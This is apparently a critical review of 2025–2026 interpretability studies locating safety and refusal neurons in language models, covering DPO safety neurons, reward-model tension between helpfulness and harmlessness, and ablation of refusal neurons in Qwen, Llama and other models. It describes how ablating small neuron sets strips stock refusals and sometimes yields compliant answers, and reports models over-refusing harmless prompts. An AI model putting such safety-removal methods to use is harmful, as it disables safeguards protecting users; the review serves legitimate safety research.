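All of this tests sufficiency. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same term for neurons whose removal consistently changes a model's output when it handles harmful queries. Under this definition the share is much smaller, less than 1%, but the two percentages measure different things. Removing a neuron can also alter an answer without making it unsafe. When Liu and colleagues ablated 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, the wording of the refusals changed but the model still produced no harmful content.

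### Training that could only rescale neurons

Chen and colleagues trained their models with (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns one multiplier for each MLP neuron's activation. They chose it so that every neuron would keep its meaning and its activations could be compared across models. In Llama 2, the multipliers amount to about 0.005% of the parameters.

This choice meant that DPO could only act through MLP neurons. The attention weights and value vectors are identical before and after DPO, so copying every MLP activation from the later model into the earlier one would make their outputs identical. Copying enough neurons was therefore guaranteed to recover the full effect of DPO, and the experiment could only show how few were needed. The result is not evidence that safety training acts on MLP layers more than on attention heads.

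Rescaling alone made the models much safer. Llama 2 reached an average cost of −11.8 on BeaverTails, compared with −13.97 for Meta's own chat version. A developer can evidently produce most of this behaviour by adjusting existing neurons, but commercial training can change every weight and may work differently. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their result, though they cite Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO barely changed the weights of toxic neurons in GPT-2.

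The restriction also complicates the evidence on stability. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, and the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, compared with about 6% for two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2. But neurons that are already very active will tend to get high change scores, because a multiplier of 1.1 changes an activation of 2 by 0.2 and an activation of 0.02 by only 0.002. The base model largely determines which neurons are very active, and it was the same in every run, which may partly explain the high overlap.

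The 5% here and the 52% to 58% in Yang and colleagues' toxicity experiments don't necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues patched every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, however slightly, so we can't tell from the size of their groups how few neurons would have been enough. Their 256 toxic neurons were the ones closest to a probe, which may not be the ones DPO changed most. Ranking neurons by change score after unrestricted DPO would make the two results comparable.

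### Neurons for food, conjunctions and brackets

The toxic neurons in GPT-2 have value vectors that promote swear words and insults. Chen and colleagues looked for similar content in the top safety neurons of Llama 2 and found none. Neuron 5293 in layer 28 promotes "sugar", "mouth" and "flesh". Neuron 4427 in layer 30 promotes "and", "with" and "which", and neuron 10075 in the same layer promotes closing brackets. Several others promote fragments of words or code with no obvious theme.

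Chen and colleagues infer that safety involves a more complex mechanism than avoiding toxic words, and they say they identified which neurons affect safety but not how. But some neurons may have ranked highly for reasons unrelated to safety. The ranking selects neurons whose activations changed a lot, and neurons for conjunctions or punctuation may be active in almost any text. DPO may also have changed the answers' style, length or layout, which would raise the scores of neurons that have little to do with harm. Because the researchers patched all 20,000 neurons together, the result can't show which of them made the answers safer.

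When the researchers computed change scores on other datasets, the neurons they found had less effect on safety than those found with safety prompts. A simple classifier given the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be harmful, with an average accuracy of 79.4% on four benchmarks it had not been trained on. Classifiers that used random neurons were less accurate on average, mainly when they used few neurons. This suggests that much of the information is also available elsewhere in the network if enough neurons are used.

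### One set of neurons, two objectives

Developers have long observed that making a model safer can make it less useful, an effect they call the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues ran DPO separately on seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons for each. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while those for the other objectives were much less similar to them. Gemma gave anomalous results on one of the safety datasets, which the researchers attributed to the dataset having only 740 pairs.

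The low correlations with reasoning suggest that the ranking does not only pick out neurons that are active in any text, since those should have produced nearly the same list for reasoning as for safety. Still, some of the similarity between safety and helpfulness may come from the kind of conversation in their main datasets, which are two halves of the same Anthropic collection.

About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100. The researchers swapped the activations of the neurons on both lists between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. They measured both qualities on BeaverTails, using a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for safety, where a higher cost means a less safe answer.

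| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model with helpfulness activations: cost | +9.7 | +7.4 | +2.8 |
| Safety model with helpfulness activations: helpfulness | +9.3 | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| Helpfulness model with safety activations: cost | −12.9 | −11.9 | −8.3 |
| Helpfulness model with safety activations: helpfulness | −3.5 | −1.1 | −2.9 |

In every model, the patch moved both measures towards their values in the model that supplied the activations. DPO had lowered Llama 2's cost on BeaverTails by 9.4, and patching in the helpfulness activations raised it by 9.7, which cancelled the whole improvement. In Gemma, the patch cancelled about half of it. This comes closer to a test of necessity than the earlier patching did, although the replacement values came from a model with a different objective rather than from the model before DPO.

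Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations of the same neurons. The swap supports the claim that these neurons can make behaviour safer or more helpful. It is less certain that they cause the trade-off, because BeaverTails consists of questions meant to elicit harmful answers, and refusing such questions is safer and less helpful almost by definition. The experiment didn't measure helpfulness on ordinary requests, where an alignment tax would matter.

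The two models also learned their objectives separately. Their shared neurons ended up with different activations, but a model trained on both objectives might learn activations that serve both reasonably well, for instance by responding differently to harmful and harmless requests.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Chen and colleagues used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so they could not examine the stage of RLHF in which helpfulness and harmlessness are first combined. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied that stage directly in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both together. Using six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families (up to 1.7 billion parameters) and three random seeds, they trained 54 reward models in total.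 They updated all the weights, so their results don't depend on the restriction in Chen and colleagues' training.

The models trained on one objective mostly preferred the same kind of response whatever the request. On the XSTest benchmark, the harmlessness models preferred the refusal in 98.7% of cases where refusing was right, but preferred the answer in just 5.8% of cases where the prompt only sounded dangerous and deserved an answer. The helpfulness models usually preferred the answer, scoring 11.5% and 91.4% on the same two measures. The mixed models scored 86.1% and 63.9%, so they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart to some extent.

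Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over the data for an objective, then set the top 10% of neurons to zero. In the harmlessness models, accuracy on safety tasks fell by about 12 percentage points and accuracy on helpfulness tasks rose slightly. In the helpfulness models, accuracy on helpfulness tasks fell by 7 points and accuracy on safety tasks rose by about 5. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote the objective they were selected for and often suppress the other.

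The results for individual tasks suggest a simpler interpretation. In each task in the table, the reward model chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Accuracy, before → after ablation | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests: prefer the refusal | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| XSTest: prefer the refusal | 98.7% → 71.2% | 11.5% → 27.5% |
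| XSTest: prefer the answer | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Easy comparisons of answer quality | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| Answers to a similar but different question | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

Every figure moved towards 50%, whether it started above or below. A reward model that had lost part of its signal would show the same pattern, making more mistakes on tasks it used to get right and fewer on tasks where its preference was systematically wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the scores became weaker and clustered around zero after ablation. The neurons matter to the reward, since removing random neurons did less damage, but the gains on the opposing objective could occur even if these neurons suppress nothing.

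The effect also varied between models. Ablation cut average accuracy on safety tasks by 24 points in the largest SmolLM2 harmlessness model but barely changed it in the corresponding GPT-2 Large model. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the GPT-2 Large result to a peculiarity of that model.

### Do the reward models support the same explanation?

The sets of helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets are equally large, they share about two-thirds of their neurons. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. That baseline is high because both sets are concentrated in the late layers. Two sets drawn at random from the whole network, each containing a tenth of its neurons, would overlap by only about 5%.

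Even the comparison with 30% probably overstates what the objectives have in common. Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons for being highly active, not for changing during training or for responding differently to good and bad answers. Any neuron that is highly active on all conversational text will therefore appear in both sets. They also tried selecting neurons by how much they changed, using a method similar to Chen and colleagues', but ablating those neurons had less effect. This is unsurprising, since setting a very active neuron to zero disturbs the network more. A better baseline would be the overlap with the most active neurons of the same model on unrelated text.

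Their interventions on the mixed models are more relevant to the explanation. Ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons specific to either objective lowered it by about 1 point or less. The shared group is probably about twice as large as each of the others, but that explains only part of the difference.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On safety tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. If every patch had some effect, −0.5 means the two patches had opposite effects in three-quarters of cases. On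 helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to indicate a conflict.

On safety tasks, the reward-model results match those of Chen and colleagues' swap. In both, the same neurons push the model in opposite directions depending on the objective they were trained for. This agreement is not fully independent, because both groups used HH-RLHF, and it doesn't extend to ordinary helpfulness. Neither study shows that the neurons themselves create the conflict. If one dataset rewards refusals and the other rewards answers, models trained on them must differ somewhere, and the late layers that feed the final score are an obvious place.

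Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes a different source of failure in reward models. Liu's hypothesis is that the models develop specialised circuits for rare kinds of preference, and that these circuits are unreliable because they are trained on little data. Liu suggests comparing activations on rare and common cases to find these circuits, then using patching to confirm their role, but reports no experiments. Tanwar and Atanasova chose neurons with high average activation, so their selection is unlikely to include any that respond only to rare cases.

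The size of the network may also matter. In the SmolLM2 family, models trained on both objectives were less accurate on held-out preference pairs than the average of the two specialised models, by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. A larger network may have enough capacity to keep the objectives apart, in which case competition over neurons would mostly affect small models. But GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, since its largest version lost about as much accuracy as its smallest. Chen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters or more, but did not train one on both objectives.

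## Refusal in Qwen3-4B: fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Chen and colleagues had to copy the activity of about 20,000 neurons to reproduce most of DPO's effect on safety. Liu and colleagues report a much smaller set for a narrower behaviour. Using perturbation probing, a method they published in April 2026, they identified 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons and found that removing them changed the form of most refusals. They conclude that these neurons control the refusal template, the stock wording of a refusal, and that the model's unwillingness to help comes from elsewhere in the network. The evidence that the neurons affect the wording is strong. It is less clear whether removing them also makes the model more willing to help, because the number of compliant answers varies widely between the paper's tests.

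### The logit gap and its direction

Perturbation probing starts from the logit gap at the first token of the answer, which is the mean logit of tokens that open a refusal minus the mean logit of tokens that open a compliant answer. If two refusal tokens have logits of 14 and 10 and two compliant tokens have logits of 7 and 5, the gap is 12 − 6 = +6, which predicts a refusal.

A transformer calculates each logit by multiplying its final vector h by a fixed vector for that token, known as the token's unembedding vector. Subtracting the average unembedding vector of the compliant tokens from that of the refusal tokens gives the gap's direction, d, and

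gap = d · h

apart from a constant that some models add. The direction depends only on the model's weights and on the researcher's choice of tokens. This makes the method easy to adapt. With "No" and "Yes" as the two sets, for instance, the same formula measures whether a model agrees with a false statement. It also ties every result to particular words.

Other work supports using the first token as a sign of refusal. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) describes a detector for toxic prompts based on the probability that the answer will begin with a refusal token. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and almost none of its other answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" in Qwen3-8B. Compliant answers open in more varied ways. In Llama, 31% of the answers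 that weren't refusals began with "The" and 28% with "To", and a gap based on "Sure" and "Here" includes neither.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answer unless the user turns this mode off, so the first token normally begins the reasoning, not the answer. The refusals that Liu and colleagues quote begin immediately, which suggests that the researchers turned the reasoning off. Their results may not apply to answers that follow reasoning.

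### How the method scores a neuron

Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts on subjects such as weapons, drugs, fraud and hacking. They ran the model once on each prompt and once on an altered copy in which they had scrambled letters within the dangerous words. A reader still recognises such a word, but the model receives different tokens, which disrupts its response to the word. From these two forward passes they calculated a score for every MLP neuron:

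score of neuron i = cᵢ × (m′ᵢ − mᵢ), with cᵢ = d · vᵢ

Here mᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, m′ᵢ is its activation on the altered one, and vᵢ is its value vector. The coupling cᵢ is how much one unit of activation directly raises or lowers the gap. Multiplying cᵢ by the change in activation gives how much this neuron directly changes the gap when the prompt changes.

The made-up neurons below show why both factors and their signs matter. The last column is the coupling times the original activation, which is how much each neuron adds to the gap before any alteration.

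| Neuron | Coupling | Activation, original → altered | Score | Adds to the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.5 | 6 → 2 | −2 | +3 |
| Q | −0.5 | −6 → −2 | −2 | +3 |
| R | −0.5 | 6 → 2 | +2 | −3 |
| S | +0.01 | 30 → 10 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

For P, the score is 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2, so scrambling the word removes two units of refusal signal that P had supplied. Ablating P lowers the original gap by 3. Neuron S's activation changes by far the most, but S has almost no connection to the gap, so ablating it would have little effect. Neuron R changes as much as P but works against refusal, so ablating P and R together leaves the gap unchanged. Liu and colleagues met this problem when they ranked neurons by change in activation alone. Ablating the top 50 neurons on that list had less effect than ablating the top 10, because the effects of the additional neurons partly cancelled those of the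 first 10.

Their final ranking doesn't fully use the sign, however, because they combine the 16 prompts by taking the root mean square of each neuron's scores, which is never negative. P, Q and R would all score 2. The ranking is still better than one based on activation alone, because it excludes neurons like S, but only an ablation can distinguish a neuron that supports refusal from one that opposes it.

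Of the 50 highest-ranked neurons, 22 have a positive coupling and 28 a negative one. Liu and colleagues call the first group gatekeepers, which promote refusal, and the second amplifiers, which suppress compliance. A neuron with a negative coupling raises the gap only when its activation is negative, as Q's is. The gated neurons in Qwen models can have negative activations. Ablating both groups together lowered the gap by an amount within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects, so the groups act largely independently.

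The method's main attraction is that it needs little computation. Testing neurons one at a time would take at least one run of the model for each of the 350,208 neurons, whereas perturbation probing ranks them all with two runs per prompt and no gradients. This ranking only yields candidates. To get causal evidence, Liu and colleagues ablate, patch and restore the chosen neurons as a group in a validation sweep of about 150 further runs. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model of this size.

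### Ablating, copying and restoring the neurons

| Intervention | Effect on the refusal gap |
|---|---|
| Ablating the 50 neurons, 16 original prompts | Falls by 64% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers | Rises by 0.2% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from early layers | Falls by 0.7% |
| Copying the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | Explains 89.5% of the gap |
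| Restoring the 50 activations on altered prompts | Recovers 107.7% of the gap |
| Ablating the 50 neurons, 200 new prompts | Falls by 56.6% |

The effect was similar on new prompts from HarmBench about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. On the original prompts, the effect levelled off at about 37 neurons, and Liu and colleagues used 50 for the other tests.

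Much of the large contrast with random neurons comes from how the 50 neurons were selected. The gap is linear in the final vector, so Liu and colleagues could predict the effect of ablation by adding up what the 50 neurons contribute along d. They predicted a fall of 38.5 units and measured 37.9. This confirms that later layers do little to compensate for the loss. It also means that the fall in the gap follows almost directly from the selection, since they chose neurons for their effect on the gap and then removed that effect. Random neurons had little effect to remove. A more demanding control would scramble harmless words, select 50 neurons by the same score and ablate those. If the gap fell as far, the original 50 would have no special connection with danger.

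Copying the activations is more informative. It made the model refuse all six harmless prompts that Liu and colleagues tried, so the neurons must activate differently on harmful and harmless prompts, unlike a component that only has to be on for any refusal to occur. But six prompts is a small sample, and the patch could work simply by making "I" or "Sorry" the most likely first word, after which the model may complete the stock refusal regardless of what it has inferred about the request.

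The 107.7% restoration means that the gap ended slightly larger than it was originally. Liu and colleagues take this as a nearly complete causal account. That holds only if scrambling the words had removed much of the gap, because restoring a small loss would also bring the total close to 100%.

A fall of 57% to 64% also leaves the average gap well above zero. Since a positive gap predicts a refusal, the model should have kept refusing most of these requests in its usual words. It did not, because many of its new answers began with words such as "Hacking" or "Creating", which are in neither of the two sets the gap compares. The sign of the gap matched the unaltered model's answers well, but it is a poor guide to the model's answers after ablation.

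### Stability across prompts and words

Liu and colleagues selected neurons separately from two random halves of their prompts, and 47 of the 50 appeared in both lists. They also tried other ways of altering the prompts. The list they got by scrambling dangerous words shared 32 neurons with the list they got by replacing those words with blanks. A third list, from a comparison with prompts matched by topic, shared 36 neurons with the scrambling list and 31 with the blanking list. Two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one neuron, so the core of the set doesn't depend on a particular kind of alteration.

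The choice of tokens made more difference. Cutting the compliant set from five tokens to two kept 78–86% of the neurons, while expanding the refusal set from one token to three kept only 54%. Switching to an entirely different refusal token kept just 30%, or 15 of the 50. Liu and colleagues say this is expected because a new token defines a new direction and therefore a different circuit.

If the neurons carried a general decision to refuse, changing the word used as a marker for refusal should leave most of them on the list. A list that changes with the word probably consists in large part of neurons that promote that word. Liu and colleagues report results in an appendix that support this interpretation. When they selected neurons for different words in the opening of a refusal, the lists shared only 1 to 5 of their 50 neurons.

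### What the model wrote instead

To see how the answers changed, Liu and colleagues gave the model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, with and without the 50 neurons. They labelled each answer as a stock refusal, a warning that gives no help, an unclear response or compliance. They report that the format changed in 80% of cases and list these transitions:

| Before → after ablation | Answers | Share of 520 |
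|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal → warning | 296 | 57% |
| Stock refusal → unclear | 96 | 18% |
| Unclear → stock refusal | 7 | 1% |
| Stock refusal → compliance | 3 | 0.6% |

In one example, before ablation, the model answered a request about hacking with "I'm unable to assist with that request" and then said that hacking into someone's computer was illegal and unethical. After ablation, it left out the first sentence, began by saying that hacking was illegal, and added a remark about legal consequences.

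This is the basis for Liu and colleagues' main claim that the neurons control which form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses. The three answers they classed as compliance all concerned cybersecurity and contained disclaimers. One, answering a request for help hacking voting systems, began by calling software for that purpose illegal and unethical.

The 96 unclear answers fit the claim less well. The ablated model produced a title and an opening paragraph when asked for an article denying climate change, and began a short story when asked for a text that glorified suicide. Liu and colleagues consider this category more concerning than the warnings and say that some of these answers later change course. Counting every unclear answer as compliance would raise the total from 3 (0.6% of the requests) to 99 (19%). The true figure probably lies between the two, depending on how the answers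 continue.

The seven changes in the other direction all involved requests about suicide. The model went from "I am unable to" to "I cannot", which Liu and colleagues describe as a stronger refusal. They attribute this to a partly separate set of neurons for this subject, 66% of which are also in the general set. But the two replies offer equally little help, so labelling the first unclear and the second a refusal shows that the labels depend on wording.

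### Evidence that wording and decision can come apart

Training experiments show that a model can learn to decline without learning the stock phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into an opening statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on the statement alone, the rationale alone or both, using 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful requests from AdvBench and with requests from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless.

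| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless | Mistral-7B: harmful | Mistral-7B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Both | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |

Models trained only on rationales declined harmful requests almost as reliably as the others, using much the same kind of warning that Qwen3-4B gives after ablation. This makes Liu and colleagues' interpretation plausible. The results also suggest that the wording affects what a model refuses, since models that had learned the stock statement refused far more harmless requests, most often when the statement came at the beginning of the answer. Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening encourages a model to react to dangerous-sounding words instead of the request as a whole. If so, neurons that control the template may also influence which harmless requests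 a model turns down. Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show that preference training has the same effect.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation inside trained models. They calculated refusal directions in the residual stream for 11 kinds of request, from crime to questions with missing information. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat refuse most requests, including harmless ones. Their effects differed mainly in the style of refusal. For example, directions from requests that treated the model as a person produced statements that it was not human, while safety directions produced references to harm or the law.

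Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds of request turned 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests into responses that a classifier no longer counted as refusals, while removing most single-category directions had much less effect. Whether a model refuses at all therefore seems to depend on a signal that different kinds of refusal share. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already produced unsafe answers by removing one direction from the whole residual stream. Liu and colleagues present their 50 neurons as sources of this direction within the MLP layers. If ablating these neurons really leaves the model unwilling to help, they can supply only part of the direction.

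The judgement that a request is harmful may be a third component, separate from both the decision to refuse and the wording. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the end of the whole prompt. They then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. The design is useful because a model that judges the request harmful has to answer with a word of agreement instead of one typical of refusal. Ablating Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons during this task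 would show whether they affect the judgement of harm or only the vocabulary of refusal.

The position of the 50 neurons also suggests that they belong to a late stage, since nearly all of them lie in the last fifth of the network. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces refusals in Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the final one. In ten examples, "sorry" became the leading prediction only at block 22 or 23 of 28. This shows when the model chooses the word, but the paper points out that it doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues from the architecture that, because MLP neurons can't compare words, any safety signal they carry at the end of the prompt must come from information that attention has already brought there.

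### Three proposed layers of safety

Liu and colleagues ablated progressively more neurons and describe three layers of safety behaviour. The outermost is the stock refusal, which disappears when they ablate the 50 neurons. The next is the warning that a request is illegal or dangerous, which survives the ablation of 500 neurons. The deepest is factual knowledge used to rebut a harmful premise, which they call indestructible under all the conditions they tested. They attribute the stock refusal to RLHF and the warning to pre-training, and say that attention and skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each network layer, support the two deeper layers of behaviour.

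The evidence for the first layer is direct, because removing a specific set of neurons removes the behaviour. For the other two it is mostly negative. Liu and colleagues ranked all the neurons by their effect on the first word of a refusal. Warnings survive the removal of the top 500, so those neurons don't produce them, but other MLP neurons might. Locating the second layer would require measuring the warning itself, for instance by the gap between tokens such as "illegal" and neutral alternatives, and then repeating the search. The reference to skip connections leaves open which earlier components produced the warning, because a skip connection computes nothing and only passes on the output of the model's earlier layers.

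The survival of a warning also doesn't show that it came from pre-training. Qwen3-4B learned from the answers of larger Qwen3 models, which may well have contained the same sentences about law and ethics. Kim and Kim's models learned to give such warnings from a few hundred fine-tuning examples. Some independent evidence does support an earlier origin. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% of harmful requests. Some reluctance therefore exists before chat training. Running Liu and colleagues' 520 requests on the base version of Qwen3-4B would show whether it gives the same warnings.

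The description of the deepest layer as indestructible conflicts with another result in the paper. When Liu and colleagues ablated the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, all 14 prompts the model had originally refused "flipped" to compliance. Either factual objections don't prevent compliance, or compliance means something different in that test.

### Counts that disagree

The same problem affects the main result. In the test that recorded 14 flips with 1,000 neurons, ablating the standard set of 50 turned 12 of the 14 refusals (86%) into compliance. On AdvBench, ablating 50 neurons in the same model produced 3 compliant answers in 520. An appendix gives different figures for a Qwen model, presumably the same one. Ablating the neurons for the first token produced 6 compliant answers out of 16, and ablating a larger set produced 15.

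Chance can't explain a difference between 86% and 0.6%. Counting all the unclear AdvBench answers as compliance would raise the AdvBench rate only to 19%. Counting the warnings as well would raise it to 76%, which is close to 86% given that the smaller test used only 14 prompts. The smaller test therefore probably counted any answer without a stock refusal as compliance. If so, both tests found the same thing, and the smaller test's use of "compliance" is misleading. Alternatively, the 12 answers may have contained real help, which would mean that the AdvBench labels are too lenient or that the model was unusually easy to stop from refusing on those 14 prompts.

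The short answers add to the uncertainty. The smaller test generated only 60 tokens per prompt, which is enough to see how an answer opens but often not whether a warning is followed by instructions. Other researchers measure the opening and the full answer separately. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a similar first-token measure, and in one of its models all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Even so, it bases its claims about behaviour on answers of up to 512 tokens, which a separate classifier checks for harmful content. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also separates the two when it studies Qwen3-1.7B's admissions that it doesn't know something, on the grounds that an opening makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it.

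Applying one scoring scheme to all of Liu and colleagues' tests would settle the matter. Raters who don't know which answers come from the ablated model could judge whether each complete answer contains a stock refusal and, separately, whether it gives usable help. The scheme should also cover answers generated after ablating random neurons. Liu and colleagues generated no such answers in the smaller test, because ablating random neurons had moved the gap by less than 1%.

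The results also differ on how few neurons are enough. Ablating the top 10 lowered the gap by 1.8% on the 200 HarmBench prompts, but by 56.2% in a comparison with gradient-based methods. Ablating the top 20 lowered it by 39.7% on HarmBench. On the 16 original prompts, ablating just the top two lowered it by about 14%. With 50 neurons ablated, the HarmBench test and the gradient comparison gave similar reductions, 56.6% and 61.2%.

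This pattern would arise if the two tests used roughly the same 50 neurons in a different order, with the most influential ones near the top of one list and between 11th and 20th place on the other. The stability checks can't rule this out because they compare which neurons are on each list, not their order. Differences between the prompts may also contribute, but it would be strange if ten neurons mattered greatly for one set of harmful requests and hardly at all for another while fifty mattered equally for both. Testing one ordered list on both sets of prompts would separate the two explanations. Until then, the result for 50 neurons is more reliable than any claim about the top 10.

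Two smaller discrepancies are easier to explain. The AdvBench transitions in the table add up to 402 answers, or 77%, whereas 80% would be about 416. The remaining 14 or so may be changes that Liu and colleagues did not list, and a full table of labels before and after ablation would show what they were. The second discrepancy is that the gap on the 16 original prompts falls by 64% in one test and 49% in another. Liu and colleagues attribute the variation between their figures to differences between sets of prompts, but that can't be the reason here because both tests used the same prompts. The figures probably differ because the second test used the highest logit in each set of tokens, while the paper defines the gap by the average.

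The uncertainty about compliance affects how to describe the risk. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, where all three researchers work, published a summary that gives the 80% figure but omits that only 3 answers were compliant. It describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker with access to a model's internals could disable, and recommends external filters, including the company's own product. The paper also calls the layer thin, but it says that robust safety behaviour lies beneath it and describes the method as poorly suited to attacks. The paper's description fits Qwen3-4B better if the 12 flipped answers were warnings, but Unit 42's is closer to the truth if they contained usable help.

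## Refusal before and after training: eight pairs of base and instruct models

Experiments on an instruct model alone can't show how much of its refusal mechanism existed before it learned to follow instructions. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), of the AI company Nous Research, therefore applied one procedure to the base and instruct versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and benign prompts. Refusals fell by 36% to 98% in the instruct models and changed little in most of the base models. The researchers infer that training turns a structure already present in the base model into a "refusal gate". The drop in refusals in instruct models is large, but the evidence for a reused structure is much weaker,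 and part of the drop may be a change in wording.

### Selecting neurons by contrast

The method, contrastive neuron attribution, records each neuron's activation at the last token of every prompt and calculates

difference for neuron i = average mᵢ on harmful prompts − average mᵢ on benign prompts

Herring and colleagues rank the neurons by the absolute size of this difference. They exclude any neuron that is among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts, since such neurons respond to almost any text. According to Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 0.1% is about 459 neurons. (The paper lists 16 layers for this model, apparently by mistake.)

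Unlike perturbation probing, this ranking doesn't account for what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so a neuron that doesn't affect refusal, like B in the three-neuron example, can rank high. The same problem occurs in real models. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), six neurons that controlled refusal were all among the top 50 of 301,056 by activation difference, but the neuron with the largest difference was not one of the six.

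The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic. The harmful ones are about how to pick a lock or hotwire a car, and the harmless ones are about how to bake a cake or change a tyre. A neuron that responds to words about crime would rank highly even if it had nothing to do with refusing.

### Refusal rates

Herring and colleagues used a classifier that detects typical refusal phrases to measure refusals on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts. In the main test, they selected neurons using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. They used a smaller set of prompts in a second test, which also covered the base models.

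| | Instruct, main test | Relative fall | Instruct, second test | Base, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 62% | 43% → 20% | 2% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 44% | 58% → 26% | 4% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 62% | 89% → 5% | 4% → 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 79% | 73% → 12% | 12% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 87% | 97% → 26% | 5% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 36% | 93% → 34% | 14% → 11% |
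| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 98% | 83% → 13% | 20% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 90% | 66% → 5% | 35% → 21% |

The paper's summary gives a reduction of over 50% across all the models, but two of the eight had smaller reductions in the main test. The effects show no clear trend with model size, since the weakest are in the two models with 3 billion parameters.

The unaltered models refused at different rates in the two tests. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused 90% of the prompts in one and 43% in the other, a difference nearly as large as the effect of ablation in the main test. Herring and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set of prompts they used to select neurons, but that can't affect a baseline measured with no neurons ablated. A change in prompt format, generation settings or the list of refusal phrases could explain the difference. The comparison within each test still holds, but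 the absolute rates clearly depend on details of the set-up.

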